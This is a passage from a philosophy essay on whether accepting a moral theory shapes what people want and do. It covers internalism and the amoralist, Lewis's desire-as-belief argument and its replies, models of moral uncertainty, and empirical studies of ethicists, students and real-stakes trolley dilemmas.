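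Even if Smith's argument succeeded, it would apply only to good and strong-willed people, and he says little about anyone else who accepts a moral theory. David Brink, an externalist, thinks that moral motivation can be "widespread and predictable" without being necessary, for example because sympathy is a deep feature of human psychology. Studies of how ethicists behave offer some evidence about how predictable it is in practice.

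### The amoralist

If internalism is true, nobody can sincerely judge an act right and be wholly indifferent to doing it. Brink argues that we can imagine such a person, whom philosophers call the amoralist. In *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, Lenman treats Brink's argument as the most significant recent defence of this possibility and makes it his main target.

In Svavarsdóttir's example, Virginia asks Patrick to help some strangers who are victims of political persecution and explains why it would be right. Patrick agrees that it would be right but says he doesn't care. Nothing suggests that he is lying, weak-willed or confused about moral concepts, and nothing in the rest of his life suggests that he cares whether he acts morally.

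The traditional internalist answer is that Patrick isn't really making a moral judgement. R. M. Hare thought that such people use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what others call right, as when an unrepentant criminal tells a judge that he knows what he did was "wrong". Smith says that the amoralist tries to make moral judgements and fails. He compares her to a person blind from birth who can apply colour words correctly with the help of a device. We might hesitate to say that this person has fully mastered the concept of red, because she lacks the experiences that normally go with it. Smith suggests that the amoralist can likewise pick out right acts without having mastered the concept of rightness.

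The comparison shows that someone can use a word reliably without understanding it. But it supports internalism only if understanding rightness requires motivation in the way that understanding colour requires visual experience, and an externalist will deny this. Patrick can explain why the persecution is wrong, draw conclusions from that and correct other people's mistakes, so it is not obvious what he fails to understand.

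Svavarsdóttir treats Patrick's behaviour as an observation to be explained, rather than relying on the intuition that he is possible. One hypothesis is that he has an inclination to help that is too weak ever to show. Another is that he judges helping to be right but has no inclination to do it. Internalists rule out the second hypothesis in advance. She thinks that they must justify this, and that they can't do so by saying internalism is part of the concept of a moral judgement, because that is the point in dispute. Svavarsdóttir (2001) replies to her critics that her main aim was to undermine internalism as a constraint on theories of moral judgement.

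Johnson (2001) objects that this account neglects Virginia. Virginia can see that Patrick has no desire to be moral, yet she keeps telling him how wicked the persecution is. Johnson argues that if she thought moral considerations moved only people who already wanted to be moral, arguing with him would be pointless. Johnson concludes that Virginia must think of moral considerations as able to motivate by themselves, and that we must too.

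This argument is ingenious but not convincing. When Virginia describes the cruelty in detail, she may be appealing to Patrick's pity, which is not a desire to be moral. She may also suspect that he cares more than he admits. Doctors still tell patients who say they don't mind dying young that smoking will kill them, but this doesn't show that medical facts motivate people by themselves.

Skorupski (2001) further questions Patrick's understanding. If Patrick thinks he has a duty to help, he should accept that he is blameworthy for not helping. But it isn't reasonable to blame people for doing what they had most reason to do. So Patrick should conclude that he has most reason to help, and if he denies this, we may wonder whether he knows what blame is. Skorupski grants that Patrick could accept the whole argument and still not be moved, which refutes internalism as Svavarsdóttir defines it.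 But he thinks moral judgements often motivate by themselves. A tired driver who decides he should stop for petrol may turn off at the next station or drive past it. If he does turn off, we needn't suppose he had a separate desire to do whatever he should.

Wallace would say that Patrick has not settled whether morality gives him reasons. Wallace thinks that rational people are motivated by their own judgements about what they have reason to do, but that a person can accept that he has a moral obligation without accepting that it gives him a reason to do anything. This seems the best description of a cynic like Patrick. It also means that two equally rational people may agree on every moral verdict but differ in whether those verdicts motivate them. The same would presumably be true of a machine that knew morality without caring about it.

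### Weaker forms of internalism

Many internalists now defend a weaker, *conditional* version of the view, on which the connection between moral judgement and motivation holds only in people who meet some condition, such as being rational or psychologically normal. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* explains that the unconditional version seems too strong because depression, apathy or exhaustion can apparently remove someone's motivation without changing their moral judgement.

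Some counterexamples involve neither irrationality nor illness. Suppose a woman has worked for twenty years to help the sick and poor, because she thinks she ought to. She decides that she has done enough and loses the motivation, but still thinks she ought to do more. *Deferred* internalists reply that a moral judgement need not motivate if it is connected in the right way to others that do. Her judgement might qualify because her earlier ones moved her. On a communal version, it might qualify because beliefs like hers move people in her community. But then we could infer very little about a theory's effect on her from its effects on the community.

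Adina Roskies argues that conditional internalism risks being trivial. If being practically rational includes wanting to do what one judges best, then it is true by definition that practically rational people want to do so. She thinks stronger versions are false, citing patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain. These patients reason normally about moral questions and give ordinary answers, but they have trouble acting on those answers. They also lack the usual change in skin conductance when they see emotionally charged material, which Roskies takes as a sign that they have no motivation.

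That last inference is questionable, since skin conductance is at best an indirect measure of wanting to do something. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine reply that the patients are motivated when they make moral judgements, and that they may lack moral concepts or use moral words only in Hare's inverted-commas sense. Their replies show how hard it is to refute internalism with any patient, because one who seems motivated is no counterexample, and an internalist can question whether the judgement of one who seems unmotivated was a moral one.

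The qualifications also change what internalism implies about preferences. Without them, internalism is the claim that anyone who accepts a moral theory will want to follow it. If the claim is limited to rational people, it is mostly about what someone who accepts the theory should want, given what she believes. This is closer to saying that the theory prescribes a preference, except that the requirement comes from rationality. We can predict her desires from the limited claim only if we also know how rational she is.

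### Lewis's result about desire and belief

Rationality might still require a person's desires to match exactly her beliefs about what is good. David Lewis tried to refute this idea in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and *Desire as Belief II* (1996). He regarded it as one precise form of the view that beliefs can motivate.

Let A be any proposition, such as "the council will build the shelter", and let G be the proposition that it would be good if A were true. Write P for how probable a person thinks something is, and V for how much she desires it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The *desire-as-belief thesis* states that, for any rational person,

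V(A) = P(G).

If she is 60 per cent sure that the shelter would be good, her desire for it has a strength of 0.6.

Lewis uses Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the value of a proposition A, written V(A), is the average of the values of the different ways A could be true, each weighted by its probability given A. Suppose Mona thinks that if the council builds a shelter, there is a 25 per cent chance it will be well run, which she values at 0.9, and a 75 per cent chance it will be badly run, which she values at 0.5. If A is the proposition that the council builds a shelter, then V(A) is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.6.

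Now suppose Mona learns that the council will build the shelter. This rules out only possibilities without a shelter, so the chances that it will be run well or badly, given that it is built, stay at 25 and 75 per cent. If the values of the two cases also stay the same, V(A) is still 0.6. The requirement that learning A leave V(A) unchanged is called *Invariance*. Lewis thought it had to hold because a fully described possibility includes the facts about what is good in it, so a change of opinion about what is good can't alter its value. He says, for example, that if pain were the only good and everybody were about to suffer horribly for ever, that would be good. He gives this possibility almost no credence, but that doesn't change how he values it.

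The 1996 argument uses a requirement of decision theory. When a person learns A, her new probability for G must equal her previous P(G | A), the probability of G on the supposition that A is true.

1. Before she learns A, V(A) = P(G), by the desire-as-belief thesis.
2. After she learns A, the thesis still applies, so her new V(A) is P(G | A).
3. By Invariance, her new V(A) equals her old V(A).
4. So P(G | A) = P(G).

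The last line means that whether A is true must be no evidence about whether A is good. Some people's beliefs meet this condition at first, but ordinary learning can change that. Suppose Mona thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the council will build the shelter and, independently, a 60 per cent chance that the shelter would be good. A councillor she trusts then tells her that this council rejects only good ideas. Mona learns only that the council will build the shelter if it would not be good.

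| Possibility | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Built, and good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Built, and not good | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Not built, though it would be good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Not built, and it would not be good | 0.20 | 0 |

The remark removes the last possibility, so Mona divides the other three numbers by 0.8 to make them add up to 1 again. Before the remark, P(G) and P(G | A) were both 0.6, since P(G | A) was 0.30 ÷ 0.50. Afterwards P(G) is 0.75, but P(G | A) is 0.375 ÷ 0.625, which is still 0.6. The thesis therefore requires Mona to desire the shelter to degree 0.75, and to lower that desire to 0.6 if she next learns that the council will build it. But Invariance forbids any change at that point, so she can't satisfy both.

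The same conflict can arise whenever a person is unsure both whether A is true and whether it would be good. Requiring desire only to be close to belief, or proportional to it, does not remove the conflict. If the councillor had told Mona that, if the shelter was good, the council would not build it, P(G) would have fallen to about 0.43 and P(G | A) to zero.

### Letting "good" change its meaning

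Lewis's argument requires G to be the same proposition before and after the councillor speaks. Hájek and Pettit (2004) think in *Desire Beyond Belief* that someone who believes in a tight connection between desire and belief can deny this. "Good" may be indexical, like "here", so that the proposition a sentence containing it expresses depends on the speaker and their state of mind. On a simple subjectivist theory, "the shelter would be good" means that the speaker approves of the shelter. When Mona's beliefs and desires change, the sentence may come to express a different proposition. The probability of 0.75 belonged to the old proposition, so it need not match her new desire.

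Lewis anticipated this escape and thought it "too easy". If a different proposition can play the role of G each time Mona changes her mind, there is nearly always one with the right probability, but nothing makes it the proposition that the shelter is *objectively* good. Hájek and Pettit reply that an easy escape still works. But their argument only blocks Lewis's proof. Showing that G shifts as required takes a further theory of goodness.

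Disagreement is also a problem for simple subjectivism. If Mona says the shelter would be good and her neighbour says it wouldn't, a simple subjectivist must read them as reporting their own attitudes, and both reports may be true. Hájek and Pettit suggest that if people assume their minds work alike, a difference in attitudes is a sign that one of them has gone wrong, which gives them something to discuss. That explains why they might keep talking, but not why each thinks the other's claim is false.

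The escape is more attractive for "right" than for "good". Many consequentialists think the right act is the one with the best expected results given the agent's beliefs. What "right" picks out for Mona then depends on her beliefs and changes when she learns something. People can still argue about rightness in this sense, because when they disagree about the likely results, one of them may lack information.

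The subjectivist version doesn't show that accepting a moral theory changes what one wants. If Mona's belief that the shelter is good is only a belief that she approves of it, her belief will match her desire, but only because it describes an attitude she already has. The first commenter in the LessWrong exchange was happy with this kind of moral theory, a theory of what he already valued.

*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) rejects Lewis's argument for a different reason, that Invariance is false in Jeffrey's theory as it is usually interpreted. V(A) measures how welcome the news that A is true would be, and what you already know isn't news to you. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, hearing that you will isn't exciting. As you become more certain of A, V(A) therefore moves towards a fixed neutral value, the value of learning something you already knew.

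This is a good objection to Invariance, but it doesn't save the thesis for anyone who thinks goodness is fixed. If V(A) always becomes neutral once a person learns A, the thesis implies that P(G | A) has the same neutral value whatever A is. Mona would have to think that a shelter, if the council builds it, is exactly as likely to be good as a flood, if there is one. The paper concludes that propositions about value can't have fixed contents if theses of this kind are consistent with decision theory, so this reply ends up close to Hájek and Pettit's.

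### Separating facts from values

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep the meaning of "good" fixed and restrict the thesis instead. They describe each possible world by two states, one covering all the non-evaluative facts and one covering all the facts about value. They assume that the person treats the two as independent, so the probability of a world is the probability of its factual state times that of its evaluative state. If A is purely factual and G purely evaluative, then P(G | A) = P(G). This equality still holds after the person learns further non-evaluative facts, because learning them doesn't change any purely evaluative belief.

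Mona's beliefs fitted this pattern before the councillor spoke. His remark broke the pattern because it was partly factual and partly evaluative, and Bradley and List's construction allows only factual learning. Within those limits, the thesis and Invariance are consistent.

The limits are narrow, however. "The shelter would be good" is not a purely evaluative proposition, because it depends on facts such as whether the site is contaminated. A report about the soil ought to change Mona's mind about whether the shelter would be good without changing any of her values. Only a proposition that specifies every relevant fact avoids this problem, and Bradley and List say the least objectionable version of the thesis applies only to such propositions. The assumption of independence can also fail. If Mona thinks the council has good judgement, its decision to build the shelter is evidence that the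 shelter would be good.

Bradley and List accept that facts and values are sometimes correlated in a person's beliefs. They argue that Invariance is implausible in those cases because learning A can understandably change how we evaluate A. Their example is a decathlete who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump. She prefers a world in which the scoring favours jumpers, but if she learned that she was going to sprint well, she might prefer scoring that favours sprinters. Lewis could reply that only her preference between scoring rules changes. A fully described possibility would include both the rule and her results, and learning that she will sprint well gives her no reason to rank those possibilities differently.

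In *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek prove a stronger version of the result and then list other responses to it. One could adopt a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they cause rather than what they are evidence for. One could also say that the result applies only to impossibly idealized agents, or that decision theory cannot express the view Lewis attacks. The last two responses leave open what real people should want, but anyone who adopts them gives up hope of stating the connection precisely.

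### How good, as well as how likely to be good

The thesis has another defect, unrelated to Invariance. In an example from *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard, and you are almost certain that saving Ann would be good. You want to save both of them about twice as much as you want to save only her. If your desire to save Ann has a strength of 0.95, your desire to save both should have a strength of about 1.9. But no probability is higher than 1, so the strength of your desire to save both can't be the probability that saving both would be good.

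The obvious repair is to let goodness come in degrees. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposes that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness, the average of how good it might be, weighted by probability. He argues that this is consistent with decision theory and that both Humeans and their opponents should accept it. If we calculate the average supposing that A is true, Lewis's conflict disappears. If goodness is either 0 or 1, Mona's desire for the shelter is 0.6 before the councillor speaks and stays at 0.6 afterwards and when she learns that the council will build it.

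Expected goodness also represents separately how sure an agent is that an act is wrong and how wrong she thinks it would be, which a single desire could not do. Ines was only 60 per cent sure that keeping her savings was wrong, but thought it would be very wrong if it was. If "very wrong" is 10, keeping the money has an expected wrongness of 6. A small lie that she is 90 per cent sure is wrong, but only to degree 2, has an expected wrongness of 1.8. She should be more averse to keeping the money, although she is less sure that it is wrong.

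### What Lewis's result leaves open

Lewis's result concerns ideally rational people. The example of the idle worker is enough to refute the desire-as-belief thesis as a claim about ordinary people. The result also supports the Humean theory of motivation less strongly than Lewis hoped. Michael Smith, a Humean, says that Humeans can accept that rationality requires certain desires to accompany certain beliefs. An anti-Humean can also accept Lewis's proof and still think that believing the shelter is good always brings some desire for it, because the proof is about how strong the desire has to be.

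The result is also about a person's overall ranking, since V reflects everything she cares about. If "good" means *morally* good, the thesis requires a rational person to care only about morality, which few people would accept even without Lewis's argument. If it means good by her own standards, all things considered, then her moral theory is only one influence on what counts as good, and we would learn little from the thesis about how her moral beliefs affect her desires.

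Lewis's result and the case of Ann and Bob do show that knowing how sure someone is that each option would be good isn't enough to tell us which she should prefer, even if she is perfectly rational and cares only about goodness. We also need to know how good she thinks each option would be if it came about. A utilitarian theory can supply these degrees of goodness, but a theory that only bans certain acts can't, unless we add a ranking of the kind that consequentializers construct.

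Broome's proposal would not make a theory determine what its adherents actually want either. Vera the shopkeeper can be certain of utilitarianism and calculate correctly that closing the street is better by 1.6 points. If the relevant kind of goodness is the utilitarian one, rationality requires her to prefer that the street close, which in the earlier model means giving her own interests no separate weight. She may believe that rationality requires this of her and still want the passing trade.

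## Predicting people from the moral theories they hold

Knowing that Vera is a utilitarian isn't enough to predict how she will vote on closing the street, but someone predicting her vote doesn't have to be a utilitarian himself. The idle worker made the second point in the LessWrong exchange, using the example of Alice, a consequentialist, and Bob, a deontologist. Although they disagree about moral reasoning, he thought Bob could predict what Alice would maximize without becoming a consequentialist, and that Alice could likewise predict Bob.

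This is surely right about what Alice's theory implies. An atheist can work out when an observant Muslim will break his fast during Ramadan. But that prediction depends largely on the man being observant, and calling someone a consequentialist doesn't similarly imply that she acts on her theory.

### What Bob needs to know about Alice

Suppose Alice gets a £1,000 bonus and Bob wants to predict what she will do with it. He needs to know three things about her.

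- *Her theory.* "Consequentialist" doesn't identify it. If she thinks an act is right only when it does the most good, she probably thinks she ought to give the money away. If she thinks it is enough to do a fair amount of good, she may think she can keep most of it.
- *Her factual beliefs.* If Alice thinks that a charity that drills wells does the most good, Bob should expect her to favour it, even if he has read that half the wells run dry within a year.
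- *How far her overall ranking follows her theory.* Alice may agree that she ought to give the money away but care more about replacing her kitchen.

If Bob knows Alice's moral theory and her factual beliefs, he can predict which act she will think right. To predict which act she will prefer overall, he also needs to know how morally conscientious she is, meaning how closely her overall ranking follows her moral judgements. Even then he could be wrong about what she does, because she might rank giving to the charity first but spend the money on the kitchen out of weakness of will.

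Alice needs the same kinds of information about Bob. The idle worker pointed out that deontologists think about consequences too. A woman who accepts a ban on murder must know what guns do to people before the ban can stop her from firing one. If Bob thinks lying is always wrong, whether he praises a colleague's speech depends on whether he found it dull, whether he counts polite exaggeration as lying, and how much he minds hurting her feelings.

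### Expected choiceworthiness

Alice may also be unsure which moral theory is true. Makins discusses a popular proposal for choosing in that position, which is to maximize *expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness is a number that represents how good a choice it is according to a given theory. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, who defend the proposal, treat uncertainty about morality much as decision theory treats uncertainty about the weather. If P(T) is the agent's credence in a theory T, and C(A, T) is the choiceworthiness of option A according to T, then

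EC(A) = P(T₁) × C(A, T₁) + P(T₂) × C(A, T₂) + …

with one term for each theory the agent takes seriously.

In Makins's example, a lottery winner wants to do the right thing with her winnings. She has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial, utilitarian view, on which giving the money to a highly effective malaria charity would be much better. She has a credence of 0.6 in a view that people have special obligations to their close family, on which making a few relatives financially secure would be slightly better.

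| Option | Impartial view (0.4) | Family view (0.6) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 1000 | 40 | 424 |
| Family | 10 | 60 | 40 |

The charity's total is 0.4 × 1000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and the family's is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. The winner should therefore donate, although she thinks the family view is more likely to be true. The impartial view has far more influence on the totals because it puts the options 990 points apart, while the family view puts them only 20 apart. Defenders of the rule count this sensitivity to the stakes as an advantage, and compare it to wearing a seatbelt when a crash is unlikely.

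The same sensitivity can go too far. With these numbers, the winner should donate whenever her credence in the impartial view is above about 2 per cent. A theory that an agent thinks is almost certainly false can determine what she should do if the stakes are high enough according to that theory, a problem Makins calls "swamping".

He raises two other problems. Many moral views, such as the Ten Commandments, don't assign numbers to options. Theories that do assign numbers don't specify how their units compare with those of other theories. If we multiplied every number in the family view by 100, it would still favour the family in the same proportions, but the totals would become 2,800 for the charity and 3,604 for the family. This would reverse the advice without changing either view.

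### Desires on the supposition that a theory is true

Makins thinks all three problems have the same source. The rule takes its values directly from the moral theories, so it fits only an agent whose desires exactly match whichever theory she is considering. MacAskill and his co-authors say they have in mind morally conscientious agents, who prefer doing right to doing wrong. Makins replies that conscientiousness comes in degrees. A person who compromises between morality and self-interest, as Sen and Hausman think people do, may deserve moral criticism, but she isn't irrational in the sense relevant to decision theory.

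He therefore replaces C(A, T) with the agent's own desire for A on the supposition that T is true. To find it, she imagines that T is true and asks how much she would want A, given everything she cares about. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

Suppose a different lottery winner has the same credences but is less conscientious. Makins doesn't give figures for such a person, so these are invented.

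| Option | Desire if the impartial view is true (0.4) | Desire if the family view is true (0.6) | Expected desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| Family | 50 | 80 | 68 |

She gives the money to her family. She does care about morality, since she would prefer the charity if she were certain of the impartial view. But she loves her relatives whichever theory is true, and an argument that the charity is a hundred times as choiceworthy doesn't make her want it a hundred times as much. She would donate only if her credence in the impartial view rose above 75 per cent, whereas the first winner needed only 2 per cent. A third winner might prefer to help her family even supposing the impartial view is true, and then no argument for that view would change what she did.

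All these winners could give the same answers to a questionnaire about moral theories. If Bob knew only their credences, he would have to make the same prediction about each.

Makins's proposal also handles theories that don't assign numbers. In another of his examples, someone who gives some credence to an absolute ban on dishonesty is deciding whether to tell a friend the painful truth about her singing. The ban doesn't specify how bad a lie would be, but the person can suppose that it is correct and ask how much he would then want to tell the truth. Whether swamping occurs therefore depends on the person, since a theory with enormous stakes dominates the decision only if the agent would care enormously about them if the theory were correct. Internalism is compatible with this unless moral motivation always overrides every other kind, in which case swamping returns.

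Expected choiceworthiness and Makins's alternative are both accounts of what it is rational to choose, and neither implies that people make these calculations. Makins's alternative is the more promising model of behaviour, because it allows for conscientiousness and Makins treats desirability as a real psychological quantity. But to predict Alice's choice, Bob must learn her desires from something other than that choice. If he waits until she buys the kitchen and then concludes that she wanted it more, he hasn't predicted anything. He could instead ask her what she wants, or find out what she did with her last bonus.

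### Comparing desires across suppositions

Richard Bradley, one of the two philosophers who answered Lewis by separating facts from values, objects to adding up desires in this way. He thinks a supposition is a standpoint from which a person evaluates things and isn't part of what she evaluates. If so, she can compare the charity with her family only within a single supposition, such as that the impartial view is true. But the calculation requires her to compare the charity on the supposition that the impartial view is true with her family on the supposition that the family view is true. The less conscientious winner prefers the charity by 20 points on one supposition and her family by 60 points on the other, and the totals are meaningless unless both sets of points are on the same scale.

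Makins replies that people compare desires held on different suppositions all the time. Bradley himself says that he might find going to the beach desirable if the day is sunny but not if it is rainy. We also compare beliefs in this way. We can ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive skin test. Makins accepts that comparing desires may be difficult but denies that this makes the comparisons meaningless.

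Neither example quite settles the matter. The remark about the beach may only mean that going there is better than staying at home if it is sunny and worse if it rains, which compares options within each supposition. Beliefs are easier to compare across suppositions than desires are, because probability always runs from 0 to 1, while strength of desire has no obvious maximum or minimum.

People can often say how sure they would have to be before changing their minds, which is a better reason to think the comparison is possible. If the winner says she would donate only if she were more than 75 per cent sure of the impartial view, this implies that her preference for her family on one supposition is three times as strong as her preference for the charity on the other. Someone predicting her choice can use that ratio without deciding whether Bradley is right about what suppositions are.

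### Ethics professors

Several psychological studies bear on how conscientious people actually are. Most measure particular moral opinions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, and not whole theories. They are still relevant, because if someone's opinion on meat doesn't predict what she eats, the theory behind that opinion is unlikely to predict it either.

Ethics professors study moral theories for a living, so one might expect morality to influence them more than it influences most people. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 of them, along with 208 philosophers who didn't specialize in ethics and 167 professors from other departments. The questions covered voting, vegetarianism, giving to charity, donating blood and organs, keeping in touch with one's mother, answering students' emails, joining academic societies and answering surveys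 honestly. The researchers could also observe what people did on some of these issues.

Ethicists had somewhat stricter opinions on some issues, but Schwitzgebel (2011), announcing the findings in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, reports that they did not behave significantly better than both other philosophers and professors in other departments on any issue. The gap between opinion and behavior is most striking for meat. According to Schwitzgebel (2012), 60 per cent of ethicists thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other departments. But the three groups did not differ significantly when he and Rust asked whether they had eaten meat at their last evening meal.

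A professor's opinion about eating meat may still help predict whether she eats it. Suppose, hypothetically, that 25 per cent of the professors who condemned eating meat had eaten it that evening, compared with 45 per cent of those who did not condemn it. Given the share of each group that condemned it, about 33 per cent of ethicists and 41 per cent of professors outside philosophy would then have eaten meat. In groups of this size, a difference of 8 points could easily fail to be statistically significant. Opinions could therefore have affected what individuals ate without producing a detectable difference between the groups.

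They also looked at how closely people's behaviour matched their stated opinions. Of the three groups, ethicists showed the strongest connection for voting and the weakest for charity. In a later overview, *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2016) conclude that ethicists are neither more nor less likely than other professors to act in line with the moral attitudes they express.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey in German-speaking countries in 2019. They too found that ethicists behaved no better than other academics on most issues, but the ethicists did report eating less meat. The American result about meat may therefore depend partly on local habits. Schwitzgebel has suggested that ethicists, like everybody else, take their standard of conduct from their peers. If that is right, an ethicist who comes to think she ought to give away a third of her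 salary will go on giving about as much as her colleagues. In terms of Makins's model, her credence in a demanding theory has risen, but her desires on the supposition that it is true are much like her colleagues'.

### Students who study the ethics of meat

Surveys of professors can't show what happens when people adopt a moral view, because ethicists may have differed from their colleagues before they studied any ethics. Experiments are better suited to this question. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior*, found only four earlier studies with much bearing on it, two about honesty in the laboratory and two about donations to student charities. The studies showed no overall effect, but he thought they were too limited to support a conclusion.

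In 2020 Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer published a much larger study under the same title. It began with 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Some read an article by James Rachels arguing that it is wrong to eat meat, discussed it for fifty minutes, and could watch a video that included footage of factory farms. The rest did similar work on charitable giving. Cokelet and Singer expected the students who studied the ethics of eating meat to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

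About a week later, 43 per cent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those who had studied charity. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts for food that 495 of the students had bought on campus. Before the classes, in both groups, 52 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat. Afterwards, contrary to Schwitzgebel's prediction, the figure fell to 45 per cent for the students who had studied meat, while it stayed at 52 per cent for those who had studied charity.

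According to the receipts, only two of the 133 students with at least five such purchases after the class were clearly vegetarian, and one of those two had bought no meat before the class either. Many students seem instead to have bought meat a little less often. The effect showed no sign of fading over the weeks for which the researchers had data.

Individual opinions were poor predictors of what students bought. The correlation between agreeing that factory-farmed meat is unethical and the share of a student's purchases that contained meat was only −0.13, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse relationship. That opinion therefore accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation between students. Even agreement with the statement "I plan to choose non-factory farmed or vegetarian foods when they are available" had a correlation of only −0.22. The true relationships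 may be stronger, since one answer on a seven-point scale is a crude measure of what somebody thinks, and the receipts covered only some of what the students ate.

The classes therefore changed what the students thought and what they bought, but the change in opinion may not have caused the change in diet. The researchers suggest that some students may have made a definite plan to act on an opinion they already held, and that others may have found ham less appealing after seeing the video. Social influence is another possible explanation, since all the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians and some told their students so.

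Other results are less encouraging. The researchers gave every student a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, but only a third used it, and 10 per cent in each group chose a vegetarian or vegan meal. Students who had read an argument against spending money on luxuries were less inclined than the others to say they planned to avoid such spending. The researchers wonder whether the argument backfired or just made these students realize how much they would have to give up.

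The main result has held up so far. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, gave Rachels's article to 730 students in three more classes and showed half of them the video, and meat purchases again fell. They also cite an independent experiment by Jalil and colleagues with a similar result. But both experiments by Schwitzgebel's group were about meat, which they chose partly because students' opinions on it seemed likely to change. The evidence doesn't show whether studying promise-keeping for a week would make anyone keep more promises.

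### Real shocks and real money

Psychologists often ask people whether they would harm one person to save several in an imaginary dilemma, and treat those who say yes as leaning towards consequentialism. This measures a person's moral theory more closely than questions about meat do, although many people who say yes have never accepted any moral theory. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested whether the answers predict what people do when the harm appears real.

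Students first judged ten imaginary dilemmas. A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one containing five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. Another 83 students only read a description of this choice and said what they would do.

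Of the students who read the description, 34 per cent said they would not press the button. In the laboratory, only 16 per cent refrained. Among those who read the description, students who had favoured consequentialist answers to the ten dilemmas were more likely to say they would press it (with an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no connection). In the laboratory, the odds ratio for pressing it was 1.35, which was not statistically significant. Laboratory students who had favoured consequentialist answers did report less doubt and discomfort about what they did.

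Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, point out that the mouse study was not the first comparison of its kind. In an earlier experiment, where the harm was lost meals instead of shocks, 80 per cent of British participants intervened but only 49 per cent of Chinese participants did. They also criticise the mouse study for never asking students whether they thought it *right* to shock the single mouse. That is a serious gap for comparing people's conduct with their moral judgements, because a student could approve of sacrificing one person in a story and still think it wrong to shock a mouse.

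Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice*, defend the finding by arguing that their laboratory study was large enough to have at least a 97 per cent chance of detecting a connection as strong as the one in the written version. The original figures look less conclusive, because the odds ratio and test statistic they reported for the laboratory imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 2.7. That range includes both 2.14, the odds ratio in the written version, and 1, which would mean no connection.

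Later studies have found some connection between how people answer imaginary dilemmas and how they act. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), by Bostyn and colleagues, describes two studies in which 794 people had to choose between letting two others receive a painful shock and giving it to a third person. The people at risk were working with the researchers, but the shocks were real. According to *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, a Psyche article by one of the researchers, participants had answered imaginary dilemmas two weeks earlier, and those answers "moderately" predicted what they did.

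Each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to spread the shocks more evenly. Someone who shocks one person first and then lets the other two be shocked may be following one principle of fairness throughout, even though she looks like a consequentialist in the first round and a deontologist in the second. Bob would have predicted her second choice only if he had known that fairness was part of her moral view.

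Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, used real money and a much longer interval. He recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier. Each now made 15 choices about whether a trolley would destroy the $1 bonuses of participants on one track or another, and Dickinson paid some of them according to a choice picked at random. Their old answers predicted some of the new choices. People who had always minimized deaths in the earlier study were more likely to minimize the number of bonuses destroyed. The old answers were less predictive of who would act when acting destroyed as many bonuses as doing nothing, or more. Measures of "dark" personality traits such as psychopathy, taken in the earlier study, mostly did not predict the new choices. The most reliable personal predictor was a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether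 people think past a tempting wrong answer.

A connection that lasts more than four years is impressive, though losing a dollar is a very small harm. The connection may also reflect something other than a moral view. A person who reads carefully and counts correctly will tend to choose the smaller loss in both studies, whether or not she has an opinion about utilitarianism.

### When a moral view helps to predict conduct

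Knowing someone's moral theory can improve a prediction of what they will do only if people with different theories act differently. In the mouse study, someone who knew nothing about the students would have been right 84 per cent of the time by guessing that each would press the button. Most of Dickinson's participants made the utilitarian choice in every dilemma that had bonuses on both tracks but more on one. In cases like these, the situation predicts conduct so well that knowing people's theories adds little. It also adds little when all the theories agree, so Bob can predict that Alice won't murder the postman without asking which theory she holds.

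Predictions about groups can be better than predictions about individuals. The meat experiment gives good reason to expect a large class that studies Rachels's argument to buy somewhat less meat afterwards, but hardly any basis for predicting which students will buy less, even after they have said what they think.

The kind of duty probably matters too. Voting takes an hour or so, and people who think it a duty know when they have done it. A duty to give to charity may have no obvious limit, and each further donation costs as much as the last. This could explain why ethicists' conduct matched their opinions well for voting and badly for charity, though the survey didn't test this. Makins also allows a person's commitment to morality to depend on which theory she is considering and what it asks of her. If so, Bob can't measure Alice's conscientiousness once, say by checking whether she votes,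 and use the result to predict how much she will give to charity.

His best evidence is probably what Alice has done in similar cases. If she gave away her last two bonuses, he can be fairly confident about this one even if he has never heard of consequentialism. Her theory becomes more useful when circumstances change. Suppose she reads a convincing report that the wells run dry. If he knew only her habits, he would expect another donation to the same charity, but if he knew that she gives in order to do the most good, he would expect her to look for a better one.

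### What self-reports can hide

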